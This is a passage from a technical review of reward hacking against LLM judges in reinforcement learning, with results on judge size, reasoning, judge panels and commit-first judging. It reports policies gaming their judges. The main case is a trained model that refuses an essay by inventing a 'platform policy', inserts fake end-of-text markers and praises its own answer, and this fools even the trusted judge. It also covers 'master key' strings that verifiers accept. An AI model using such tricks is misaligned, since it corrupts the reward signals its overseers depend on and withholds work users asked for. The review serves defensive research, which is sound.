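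*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strong judge on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention. The judge decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was their share of the total weight. One Qwen2.5-7B policy trained with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, which costs considerably more to run. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields.

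At regular checkpoints, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. The ranges for gpt-oss-120b cover all of training.

| Judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, the panel gave no credit for most of what the policy had newly "learned" under the weak judge. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the last checkpoint. These differences are large, but each combination of judge and field had only one training run.

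Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training against GPT-4o-mini with 14B and 32B policies. At all three policy sizes, including the original 7B, the share of undeserved new credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The 32B policy exploited the judge about as much as the 7B policy did, which is some evidence that the gap between judge and policy is not decisive. This agrees with what Wang found for much smaller policies facing Qwen2.5-7B.

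The weak judge gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Both also credited claims that the answer only implied, and claims that were on the right topic but were not the ones the rubric required.

A stronger judge also can't correct a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after medical training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Using gpt-oss-120b instead of GPT-4o-mini only roughly halved the loss of overall quality.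 The rubrics are a likely reason. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or leaving something out, so even a judge that applied them perfectly would reward padding.

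## Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can output its verdict at once or write out its reasoning first. Either way it has to read the question and the policy's answer, and each token it then writes takes about as much arithmetic as a token it reads. The cost of reasoning is therefore roughly

relative cost = (tokens read + tokens written with reasoning) ÷ (tokens read + tokens written without it)

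A judge that reads a 1,000-token prompt and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning does about twice the arithmetic of one that reads the same prompt and writes only a number. The difference in waiting time is larger, because a model reads its prompt all at once but writes one token at a time. In one set of experiments, Liu and colleagues trained policies on 32 GPUs and used another 32 to run the reasoning judge. Training for 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

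### The same judges with thinking on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, measured how reasoning affects small judges. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which have a "thinking" mode that users can switch on or off. The judges chose between two responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels the better one. Random guessing would score 50%. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

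The table gives accuracy in per cent. The overall figure is the unweighted average of the benchmark's four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning (mathematics and code).

| Judge | Overall, off | Overall, on | Hard chat, off | Hard chat, on | Reasoning, off | Reasoning, on | Relative cost of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.9 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 51.5 | 70.3 | 2.2 |
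| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6 | 77.9 | 46.6 | 60.1 | 65.8 | 86.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1 | 89.7 | 60.1 | 78.8 | 77.1 | 96.1 | 1.8 |

Thinking raised accuracy by about 10 points at every judge size, mostly on mathematics, code and hard chat. On ordinary chat, the 4B judge was already right 95% of the time without thinking and gained only one point. The smallest judge stayed below 50% on hard chat even with thinking, and failed to give a readable verdict on 14% of the reasoning items.

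The 1.7B judge with thinking on was nearly as accurate as the 4B judge with it off. If compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters, the smaller judge also used about a quarter less compute. A developer with a fixed compute budget may therefore do as well with a smaller judge with thinking on as with a larger one with it off.

Other ways of helping the 4B judge were less effective than thinking. Seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points at eight times the cost, and combining repeated verdicts added 0.9 points at three times the cost. A reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 6.2 points at 1.4 times the cost, plus the cost of writing it. The exception was safety, where a rubric raised accuracy to 95.3% and thinking raised it to 87.7%.

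The cost ratios are low partly because the judges wrote some text even with thinking off. Thinking made the 4B judge's output four to seven times as expensive, but most of the total cost came from reading the prompt. With thinking on, the 4B judge cost about 1.8 times as much as with thinking off, and about 2.3 times as much as it would have if it had written only a verdict.

Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant changes altered the 4B judge's verdicts. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

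| Change | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the responses | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Name a supposed author, such as "ChatGPT" | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Attribute a response to a demographic group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Add an irrelevant story about the author | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Pad the worse response with extra words | 73.9 | 83.5 |

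Thinking helped in every case, but padding still changed about one verdict in six. The edits tested were also fixed, rather than learned by a policy in training.

### When extra reasoning is worth the cost

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, made similar comparisons with Qwen3 judges of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning again helped most with mathematics and code, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. It helped little with safety and factual knowledge and sometimes lowered accuracy, because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. The researchers also built a router that selects which cases get reasoning within a fixed budget. They tested it on benchmarks, so it is unclear how well it would work in training, where a policy might learn to write answers that the router sends to the weaker mode.

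The benefit of a longer chain of thought also depends on the model. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), gpt-oss-120b's agreement with the reference grades rose from 0.72 at minimal reasoning effort to 0.84 at the highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.84 whether it used about 2,400 reasoning tokens or 10,400, although the longer reasoning cost four times as much.

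In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, judges sometimes did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. But increasing a smaller judge's effort often gave better results for less money than using a larger judge at lower effort.

Breaking the task into smaller questions can help more than extra reasoning. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether judges notice facts missing from clinical notes. High reasoning effort raised a judge's score for detecting omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. A system that asked a separate closed question about each fact, with no reasoning, scored 0.786.

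### Training policies against reasoning judges

All these results come from fixed answers. Liu and colleagues trained policies against judges with and without reasoning to test whether reasoning also makes a judge safer as a source of rewards. Their tasks were general user requests, such as writing an essay, where no program can check the answer, so they treated gpt-oss-120b as a trusted judge. They used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train the smaller judges and to evaluate the policies.

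The smaller judges were Qwen3 models. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the non-reasoning ones, from 1.7B to 14B, to predict the trusted judge's score directly. The reasoning ones, from 1.7B to 8B, first learned to reproduce both the trusted judge's written reasoning and its score, a method called distillation. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

reward = 1 − (predicted score − trusted score)² ÷ 81

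An unreadable score earned −1. This second stage mainly fixed the format, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to below 1%.

The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, each trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, if a judge gave 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the reward was 7.4.

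Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9, but the trusted judge's scores for their answers rose and then fell. With larger judges, these scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14B judge. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, and reward hacking developed with all four.

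Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also earned nearly the maximum reward, but their scores from the trusted judge rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The 1.7B reasoning judge did less well. Policies trained with it peaked higher than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart, but then got worse.

### The refusal exploit

The sudden improvement came from a trick that Liu and colleagues found throughout the more than 100 answers they read from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. One request was for at least 350 words about habits to change to become successful. The model refused, claiming that "platform policy" prohibited writing essays. It then added a fake marker for the end of its response and a comment praising the refusal. Finally, it made up a policy that banned exactly this kind of request and repeated that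 the refusal was correct.

The trusted judge gave this answer a 9. In its reasoning, it repeated the invented ban as if it were real, concluded that refusing was correct, and stated that the answer contained no adversarial content. The judge's prompt already included an instruction to give very low scores to answers designed to manipulate it, and marked where the policy's answer began and ended. Liu and colleagues then reformatted the prompt and added rules against this trick, but the judge still missed it.

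The exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On the benchmark's creative-writing tasks, the Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39% on the harder prompts. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did worse than the Llama policy.

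Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy with an 8B reasoning judge that chose the better of two answers, which took about six times as long as scoring each answer separately. With this judge, the policy learned a more general exploit. It inserted fake end-of-text markers, praised its own answer and made up extra requirements that this answer met. GPT-4.1 often treated those requirements as the user's own and marked down the other model's answer for ignoring them. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to o3 on both.

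The trusted judge's high scores therefore don't show that the reasoning judges prevented reward hacking. The policies had learned to fool both the smaller judge and the trusted judge, which was supposed to expose the deception. Someone who looked only at the scores, or only at the benchmark, would have concluded that an 8B model had become one of the best writers available.

### What the reasoning judges needed

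Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why some led to high scores from the trusted judge. The table gives each judge's agreement with the trusted judge before policy training, measured as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Trusted judge's scores during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
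| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | similar reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | more severe hacking than at medium effort |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | better, but below high effort on average |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | rose to a high level |

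The rubrics were lists of criteria that the trusted judge wrote for each request. With them, the 14B non-reasoning judge agreed with the trusted judge slightly better than any reasoning judge did, but policies trained against it still learned to exploit it, so the rubrics were not a substitute for reasoning.

The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but only the policies trained with the distilled one scored highly with the trusted judge. Distillation evidently changed something that the agreement test did not measure.

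Reasoning effort had a large effect. The low-effort judge wrote 43 tokens of reasoning on average, the medium-effort one about 200 and the high-effort one about 980. Each learned from reasoning that the trusted judge had written at the same effort level, so the content changed along with the length. This leaves open whether a short but well-chosen set of checks could give the same benefit.

### Prompting for a chain of thought

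Telling a judge to reason step by step takes less compute than training it. Zhao and colleagues tried this with their ten master keys, the strings that contain no solution. They gave the judge a reference answer, had it reason and give a verdict five times, and took the majority verdict. The table shows the average FPR, in per cent, for an immediate verdict (before the arrow) and for reasoning and voting (after it).

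| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-70B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 → 95.5 | 12.8 → 87.6 | 83.4 → 96.7 | 79.1 → 77.9 |
| MATH | 78.7 → 81.0 | 22.1 → 51.6 | 87.7 → 82.8 | 85.6 → 42.5 |
| AIME | 54.0 → 38.1 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 89.1 → 57.4 | 82.0 → 7.9 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 → 5.3 | 9.0 → 34.6 | 66.2 → 43.4 | 55.0 → 30.8 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 → 34.5 | 15.2 → 23.9 | 76.6 → 66.8 | 83.0 → 48.4 |
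| Average | 66.8 → 50.9 | 12.6 → 40.4 | 80.6 → 69.4 | 76.9 → 41.5 |

Reasoning and voting lowered the average rate for three of the four judges but more than tripled it for Qwen2.5-7B, which had been by far the safest. Even where the average rate fell, it was still too high for training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the effect depends heavily on the model and the subject.

When they reasoned before scoring, all four judges accepted the most master keys on grade-school problems (GSM8K), fewer on MATH and the fewest on the hardest problems (AIME). A possible explanation is that the judges solve the problems themselves, as Zhao and colleagues suspected large judges do. This should happen more often when the problem is easy and the judge has room to write out a solution. Checking this would require reading the judges' reasoning on the accepted strings.

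Voting reduces mistakes that a judge makes less than half the time, but it makes more frequent mistakes even more common. If a judge accepts a string 40% of the time and its verdicts are independent, a majority of five accepts it 32% of the time. At 60%, the majority accepts it 68% of the time, and at 90%, more than 99%. The five verdicts were probably similar, because Zhao and colleagues sampled them with little randomness. They introduced reasoning and voting together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

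### Trained reasoning and prompted reasoning

The Qwen2.5 and Llama3 judges were prompted to reason with a single instruction. Qwen3's thinking mode comes from training, but mostly on solving problems rather than judging answers. Liu and colleagues' distilled judges were also trained on about 164,000 examples of a stronger model's reasoning as it scored answers. Without that extra training, the Qwen3-4B reasoning judge gave its policies higher and higher rewards, but they showed only limited improvement according to the trusted judge.

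Training a model to reason about problems doesn't reliably protect it from deceptive text. In Huang and colleagues' test, the R1-Distill-Qwen judges were easier to fool than general Qwen2.5 judges at 1.5B and 7B, and slightly harder to fool at 14B and 32B. When small judges reason about a misleading answer, they may be more likely to follow it into faulty reasoning than to detect the deception.

It is unclear why distillation made such a difference in policy training. Liu and colleagues suggest that detailed supervision of the reasoning process is critical, which would mean that the smaller judges learned a better way of judging. They may also have learned the trusted judge's blind spots. A policy that exploited those blind spots would keep scoring well with both judges, as the refusal exploit did. Having people grade the policies' answers from before and after the sudden rise in scores could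 separate these explanations.

Kenton and colleagues measured real correctness in their contest-mathematics experiment, but it is only weak evidence that reasoning helps, because they switched off the judge's reasoning and shortened its reply at the same time.

Reasoning is worth trying in a small judge for mathematics and code because it usually improves accuracy with moderate extra compute. A developer who switches it on should repeat the tests for false positives with the reasoning settings planned for training. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B's false positive rate on master keys rose from 13% to 88% with reasoning, so testing a judge without reasoning may reveal little about how it behaves with it.

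## Making the judge commit to its own answer first

A judge that reasons before its verdict usually has the policy's answer in its prompt, so a wrong answer can mislead its reasoning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) reports this in GPT-4, which misjudged answers to an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to reason step by step cut this to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut it to 3.

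Zhou studied how far training can exploit this weakness and found a remedy for questions with a single checkable answer. The judge writes its own answer first and accepts the policy's answer only if the two match.

### Errors that other judges also accept

In Zhou's self-play experiment, described earlier, Qwen3-4B was both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and trained on pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer. Training raised the share of answers it accepted to 94%, although only 20% were correct.

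The judge's verdicts caused the increase, since it disappeared when Zhou chose the pairs by gold label and changed nothing else. Using a larger model for both roles didn't help much. The judge–truth gap after training was between 0.53 and 0.64 for models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

Zhou then gave the 4B policy's answers to judges not used in the training. The table shows each judge's FPR and discrimination (true-positive rate minus FPR) on answers from before and after training.

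| Judge | FPR before | FPR after | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 0.651 | 0.906 | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 | 0.360 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 0.438 | 0.552 | 0.311 | 0.086 |

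Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although the policy was trained only against Qwen3-4B, so the policy had learned something that works on judges in general. The 14B judge was the most resistant but still accepted 77% of the wrong answers. Llama's false positive rate rose the least, but it also accepted fewer correct answers than before, so its verdicts became almost as uninformative as the others'.

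Training against a judge from another model family helped only somewhat. When the Qwen policy trained on Llama's verdicts instead of its own, the judge–truth gap still reached 0.40.

### Why a panel of judges shares the mistake

Requiring several judges to agree is a natural defence, but a panel of judges from three model families, each with a veto, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers (last row of the table), barely fewer than Llama alone. If each judge accepted half of all wrong answers and their mistakes were independent, the panel would accept only one wrong answer in eight.

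Zhou's explanation is that reference-free judges all respond to how convincing an answer looks. Call this quality *s*, and let *q₁(s)*, *q₂(s)* and *q₃(s)* be the chances that the three judges accept a wrong answer that is convincing to that degree. If all three chances rise with *s*, and the judges are otherwise independent, then

panel's FPR = average of *q₁(s)* × *q₂(s)* × *q₃(s)* ≥ FPR₁ × FPR₂ × FPR₃

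A panel whose judges share a signal can never beat independent judges with the same individual error rates. Suppose two judges each accept 90% of convincing wrong answers and 10% of unconvincing ones. If half of the wrong answers are convincing, each judge has an FPR of 0.50. Two independent judges with that FPR would both accept 25% of the wrong answers, but these two both accept 41%, which is the average of 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.1 × 0.1. If training makes 90% of the wrong answers convincing, the panel's FPR rises to 0.73. Majority votes and averages have the same weakness, because any rule in which extra approval can only help an answer will favour convincing ones.

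In Zhou's data, all three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers, while independent judges with the same error rates would have agreed on about 497. The correlation between their mistakes therefore added only 8 percentage points to the panel's FPR. Most of the failure came from the judges' individual FPRs, which training had raised so far that even an independent panel would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers.

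Using the panel as the reward led judges to accept wrong answers more often. On 128 test questions, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The FPR of Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 0.56 to 0.85, and accuracy did not change. A policy that has to satisfy several judges apparently learns errors that convince a wider range of judges.

Other work on panels, without a policy training against them, also finds shared mistakes. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth:

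effective judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, making them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or about 5%, when fewer than one such item would be expected if they were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among accurate frontier judges, even those from different companies, so replacing a panel's members with better models may make the panel less independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of several judges did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven datasets.

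A panel can still reduce errors before a policy has adapted to it. On programs from an untrained policy, Qwen3-8B alone accepted 26% of the wrong programs, while a panel of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-12B accepted 16%.

### What a policy inherits from its judge

Shared mistakes also matter when judges wrongly reject answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance used GRPO to train two policies of 7 and 8 billion parameters on factual questions. An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. With a lenient judge, the policies learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance raised the judges' threshold for acceptance.

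One strict judge, Qwen3.5-9B, rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers that the policy, Llama-3.1-8B, gave to training questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, the policy replied "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused, so it hadn't forgotten them.

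To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied the verdicts the judge gave at a more lenient threshold and changed only the twelve on former-state capitals. The policy refused 5% of questions about unseen capitals when all twelve answers earned the reward and 90% when none did. Neither its overall accuracy nor its overall rate of abstaining showed that it had mostly stopped answering questions in this category.

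A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, did not prevent the loss, because the judges were unsure about the same answers. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two policies then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had previously got right.

Wrongly accepted answers did not carry over to new questions in the same way. On the training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. The policy had mostly memorised wrong answers to individual training questions.

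This seems to conflict with Zhou's results, where the judge accepted more wrong answers on new questions too. The length of the answers may explain the difference. Zhou's policy wrote out a short solution and could learn to present it convincingly, whereas these policies answered in only a few words. Yue and Vance did find that a preference for form carries over to new questions. Judges that favoured long answers made policies write longer answers there too, in all eight runs where this could happen.

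Yue and Vance's alternative uses no judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy and treated the most common one as the correct answer if at least 20 samples agreed. On questions with less agreement, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On new questions, this method worked about as well as training on the real answer key, with an average difference of 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the policies kept about nine in ten of the former-state capitals. The method did clearly worse in one of the six combinations of policy and dataset, where the policy was often confidently wrong. Choosing how many samples must agree therefore still requires some labelled questions.

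### Committing before comparing

The majority answer in Yue and Vance's method is fixed before training, so nothing the policy writes later can change it. Zhou's remedy similarly gives the judge a fixed answer to compare against. In commit-first judging, the judge sees the question and the policy's answer, but it must write "My answer:" followed by its own result before comparing the two answers. It accepts the policy's answer only if they match. In blind solving, the judge never sees the policy's answer, and its result is compared with that answer afterwards.

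The table shows the FPR of Qwen3-4B on the trained policy's wrong answers under four procedures.

| What the judge does | Test questions | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the policy's answer | 1,319 | 0.906 |
| Recomputes the solution and rejects when uncertain | 128 | 0.719 |
| Writes its own answer first, with the policy's answer visible | 128 | 0.012 |
| Solves the question without seeing the policy's answer | 1,319 | 0.010 |

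The third figure amounts to about one accepted answer, but it is consistent with the much larger test of blind solving. With blind solving, the judge also accepted 97% of correct answers, so the low FPR didn't come from rejecting everything. The method also worked for a Llama-3.1-8B judge, which had an FPR of 0.035 when it committed to its own answer first.

Zhou concludes that the commitment made the difference, since the recomputing judge used the same model and the same answers. But two other things probably changed too. The committing judge had to follow a matching rule, while the recomputing judge could still give any score. The recompute instruction was also added to a prompt that asked only for scores and an explanation in a fixed format, so the judge may have had nowhere to do the calculation before scoring. A developer who copies only part of the procedure, such as by asking for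 the judge's own answer but leaving the final decision to the judge, can't count on the same result.

Existing software rarely includes the full procedure. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined 24 judge configurations from eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None made the judge commit first. Nine told the judge to work through the problem step by step with the policy's answer already visible, which resembles the recompute prompt that failed for Zhou.

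Blind solving also remained reliable as a training reward. Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with it three times, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With a Gemma-3-12B policy and Qwen3-4B as the blind solver, the false positive rate stayed near 0.005 in three runs. Two runs with the same random seeds but ordinary judging had led to reward hacking. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong answers from those two runs when it scored them directly.

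Accuracy barely changed in any of these runs, though. Even training on gold labels had raised the Qwen policy's accuracy by only 0.03, so the set-up left little to learn. The experiments show that blind solving can stop a policy from fooling its judge, but they don't yet show that it makes the policy much more accurate.

The judge's blind answer doesn't depend on the policy's, so the judge can solve each question once and store the result. If the policy writes 64 answers to each question, as in DeepSeekMath, one solution is enough to check all of them, and a program can often do the comparison. The stored solutions then act as an answer key, which includes any mistakes the judge made.

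### The judge's solving accuracy limits its false positives

Under the matching rule, a judge can accept a wrong answer only by producing the same wrong answer itself. It must therefore have got the question wrong, which gives

FPR = chance that the judge's answer matches a wrong answer ≤ chance that the judge's answer is wrong = 1 − solving accuracy

Solving accuracy here means the judge's accuracy when it works alone on the questions the policy got wrong. The limit applies only if the judge reaches its answer independently, rather than seeing the policy's answer and copying it after "My answer:".

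Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the questions, so its false positive rate could be at most about 0.07. The measured rate was only 0.012 because the judge and the policy usually made different mistakes. Dividing 0.012 by 0.07 suggests that when both were wrong, they gave the same answer about one time in six.

A judge that solves only 30% of the questions has a limit of 0.70. If its mistakes also matched the policy's one time in six, its FPR would be about 0.12, which still looks low. But it would also reject most correct answers, because it accepts a correct answer only when it reaches the same answer itself. If the policy is right 20% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of its correct answers, the judge rewards correct answers in 6% of all cases and wrong answers in almost 10%. About 60% of the rewarded answers are therefore wrong, compared with about 5% for the stronger judge.

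How often the judge makes the same mistake as the answer it is grading depends on the type of question. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong answers always match and the FPR equals the judge's error rate. Questions with many plausible wrong answers are safer because two wrong answers are less likely to match.

When judges scored the policy's answer directly, their ability to solve the questions gave little protection. Qwen3-4B accepted 91% of the wrong answers to questions that it could mostly solve. Under commit-first judging, higher solving accuracy lowers the highest possible FPR. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found a similar change on fixed answers, without training a policy against the judges. Across eleven judges, the ability to solve a question was only weakly correlated with the ability to judge an answer to it, but the correlation rose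 by an average of 0.35 when each judge used its own answer as a reference.

### Judges that cannot solve the task

Zhou also had judges commit to an answer first on the programming problems used to compare strict and lenient prompts. Each judge outlined its own solution before assessing the 16 programs for each problem. The table shows the judge–truth gap when Zhou picked one of the accepted programs at random. In the last column, the judge had to write a complete program instead of an outline.

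| Judge | No commitment | Outline first | Complete program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-4B | not tested | 0.308 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-14B | not tested | 0.225 | 0.197 |

Committing to an answer first made the smallest judge worse, since most of its own solutions were wrong, though the change is small enough to be partly chance. It clearly helped the 8B judge. Zhou concludes that it helps every judge except the smallest. The 4B and 14B results fit that conclusion but can't confirm it, because there are no figures for those judges before the change.

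Even the 14B judge overrated the selected programs by about 20 percentage points. Two correct programs can look completely different, so the judge can't apply a strict matching rule and has to decide how closely a program resembles its own. The limit on the FPR therefore doesn't hold exactly for code.

Gozel tested the method with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Python functions in twelve rounds of eight, and a program kept the two best from each round as starting points for the next. Half of each function's score came from tests and half from the judge. Separate hidden tests checked whether each function was correct. For each of two runs, the table shows how many of the 96 functions scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

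| Task | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the first task, the faulty functions merged intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge described what the responsible line did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. The fault disappeared when the judge compared the functions with its own correct solution.

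On the second task, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted malformed durations. One of the two runs ended with functions that had an average score of 0.99 but passed only 67% of the hidden checks, the same share as the judge's solution. Selection had evidently reproduced the judge's mistake.

Gozel argues that a developer can predict such failures by asking the judge to solve the tasks beforehand. Opus never solved the duration task in three attempts, so this check would have given some warning of the failure there. But Opus solved the interval task only once in three attempts, and committing first still worked, perhaps because the solution it committed to happened to be correct. Three attempts are too few to predict reliably whether committing first will work.

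Price and general ability also poorly predicted which judge would be hard to fool. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts, and only 4 of the 96 functions fooled it under ordinary judging.

### When solving the question makes a judge worse

Zhao and colleagues earlier suspected that large judges accept empty answers ("master keys") because they solve the question themselves. Zhou's remedy seems to contradict this, since here solving the question protects the judge. The two cases differ in what the judge compares.

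| Situation | What the judge compares | Verdict on an empty answer | Effect of better solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier working as intended | policy's answer and reference answer | reject | little or none |
| Suspected failure on master keys | judge's own answer and reference answer | accept if they match | more false positives |
| Commit-first judging | policy's answer and judge's own answer | reject | fewer false positives |

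Zhao and colleagues suspect that the judge fails by leaving the policy's answer out of the comparison, which would make a judge that solves more questions also accept more empty answers. Commit-first judging always includes the policy's answer in the comparison, and a master key such as "Solution" doesn't match any number.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, provide separate evidence that judges rely on their own answers even when they have a reference. They replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against the new references. On science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 92.7% to 35.1%. The judges mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the new reference. The problem almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with the judge's own answer.

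Larger judges did not consistently do better, although GPT-5 lost only about 2 points on the same questions. These results show that a judge's own beliefs can override the comparison it was told to make. They don't prove that self-solving explains why the master keys work, since the judges mostly rejected good answers instead of accepting empty ones.

If a reference answer exists, the judge should therefore compare the policy's answer with it, and the prompt should give the judge as little reason as possible to solve the question, for example by leaving the question out. If there is no reference, the judge should solve the question before judging the policy's answer.

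### Where the method stops working

Commit-first judging needs answers that can be clearly matched against the judge's own. Numbers and short facts usually qualify, but essays do not, because a good essay can differ from the judge's. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it gives one of many. In its test on summaries, a reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, although the increase was statistically clear under only one of two scoring methods. Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could commit to a list of criteria or a set of tests instead, but has not tried this.

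Most of the evidence also comes from grade-school mathematics, where the judge had an unusually large advantage over the policy. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the questions as the judge but only about 20% as the policy, because Zhou had suppressed the policy's reasoning. In ordinary training, the policy may match or overtake the judge. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment could solve about 67% of the contest problems. Committing to its own answers first would have limited its FPR to roughly 0.33, but the policy would have received no reward for solving problems that the judge couldn't.

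Finally, the low error rates depend on the judge and the policy making different mistakes. This is less likely if they are copies of the same model and reason in the same way. It may also become less likely during training, because the only wrong answers that earn a reward are those the judge would also give. Zhou's runs with blind solving lasted two rounds, which may be too short for a policy to learn the judge's mistakes. A developer can check for this by measuring how often the policy and the judge give the same wrong answer on questions with gold labels, and whether this happens more often as training continues.

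## Fine-tuned verifiers and rule checks

If a question has a reference answer, a rule program can often grade the policy's answer without a language model. The program extracts the final answer, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference. Master keys such as "Thought process:" rarely work on such a program because they don't match the reference. When the program makes a mistake, it usually rejects a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

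### What rule programs miss

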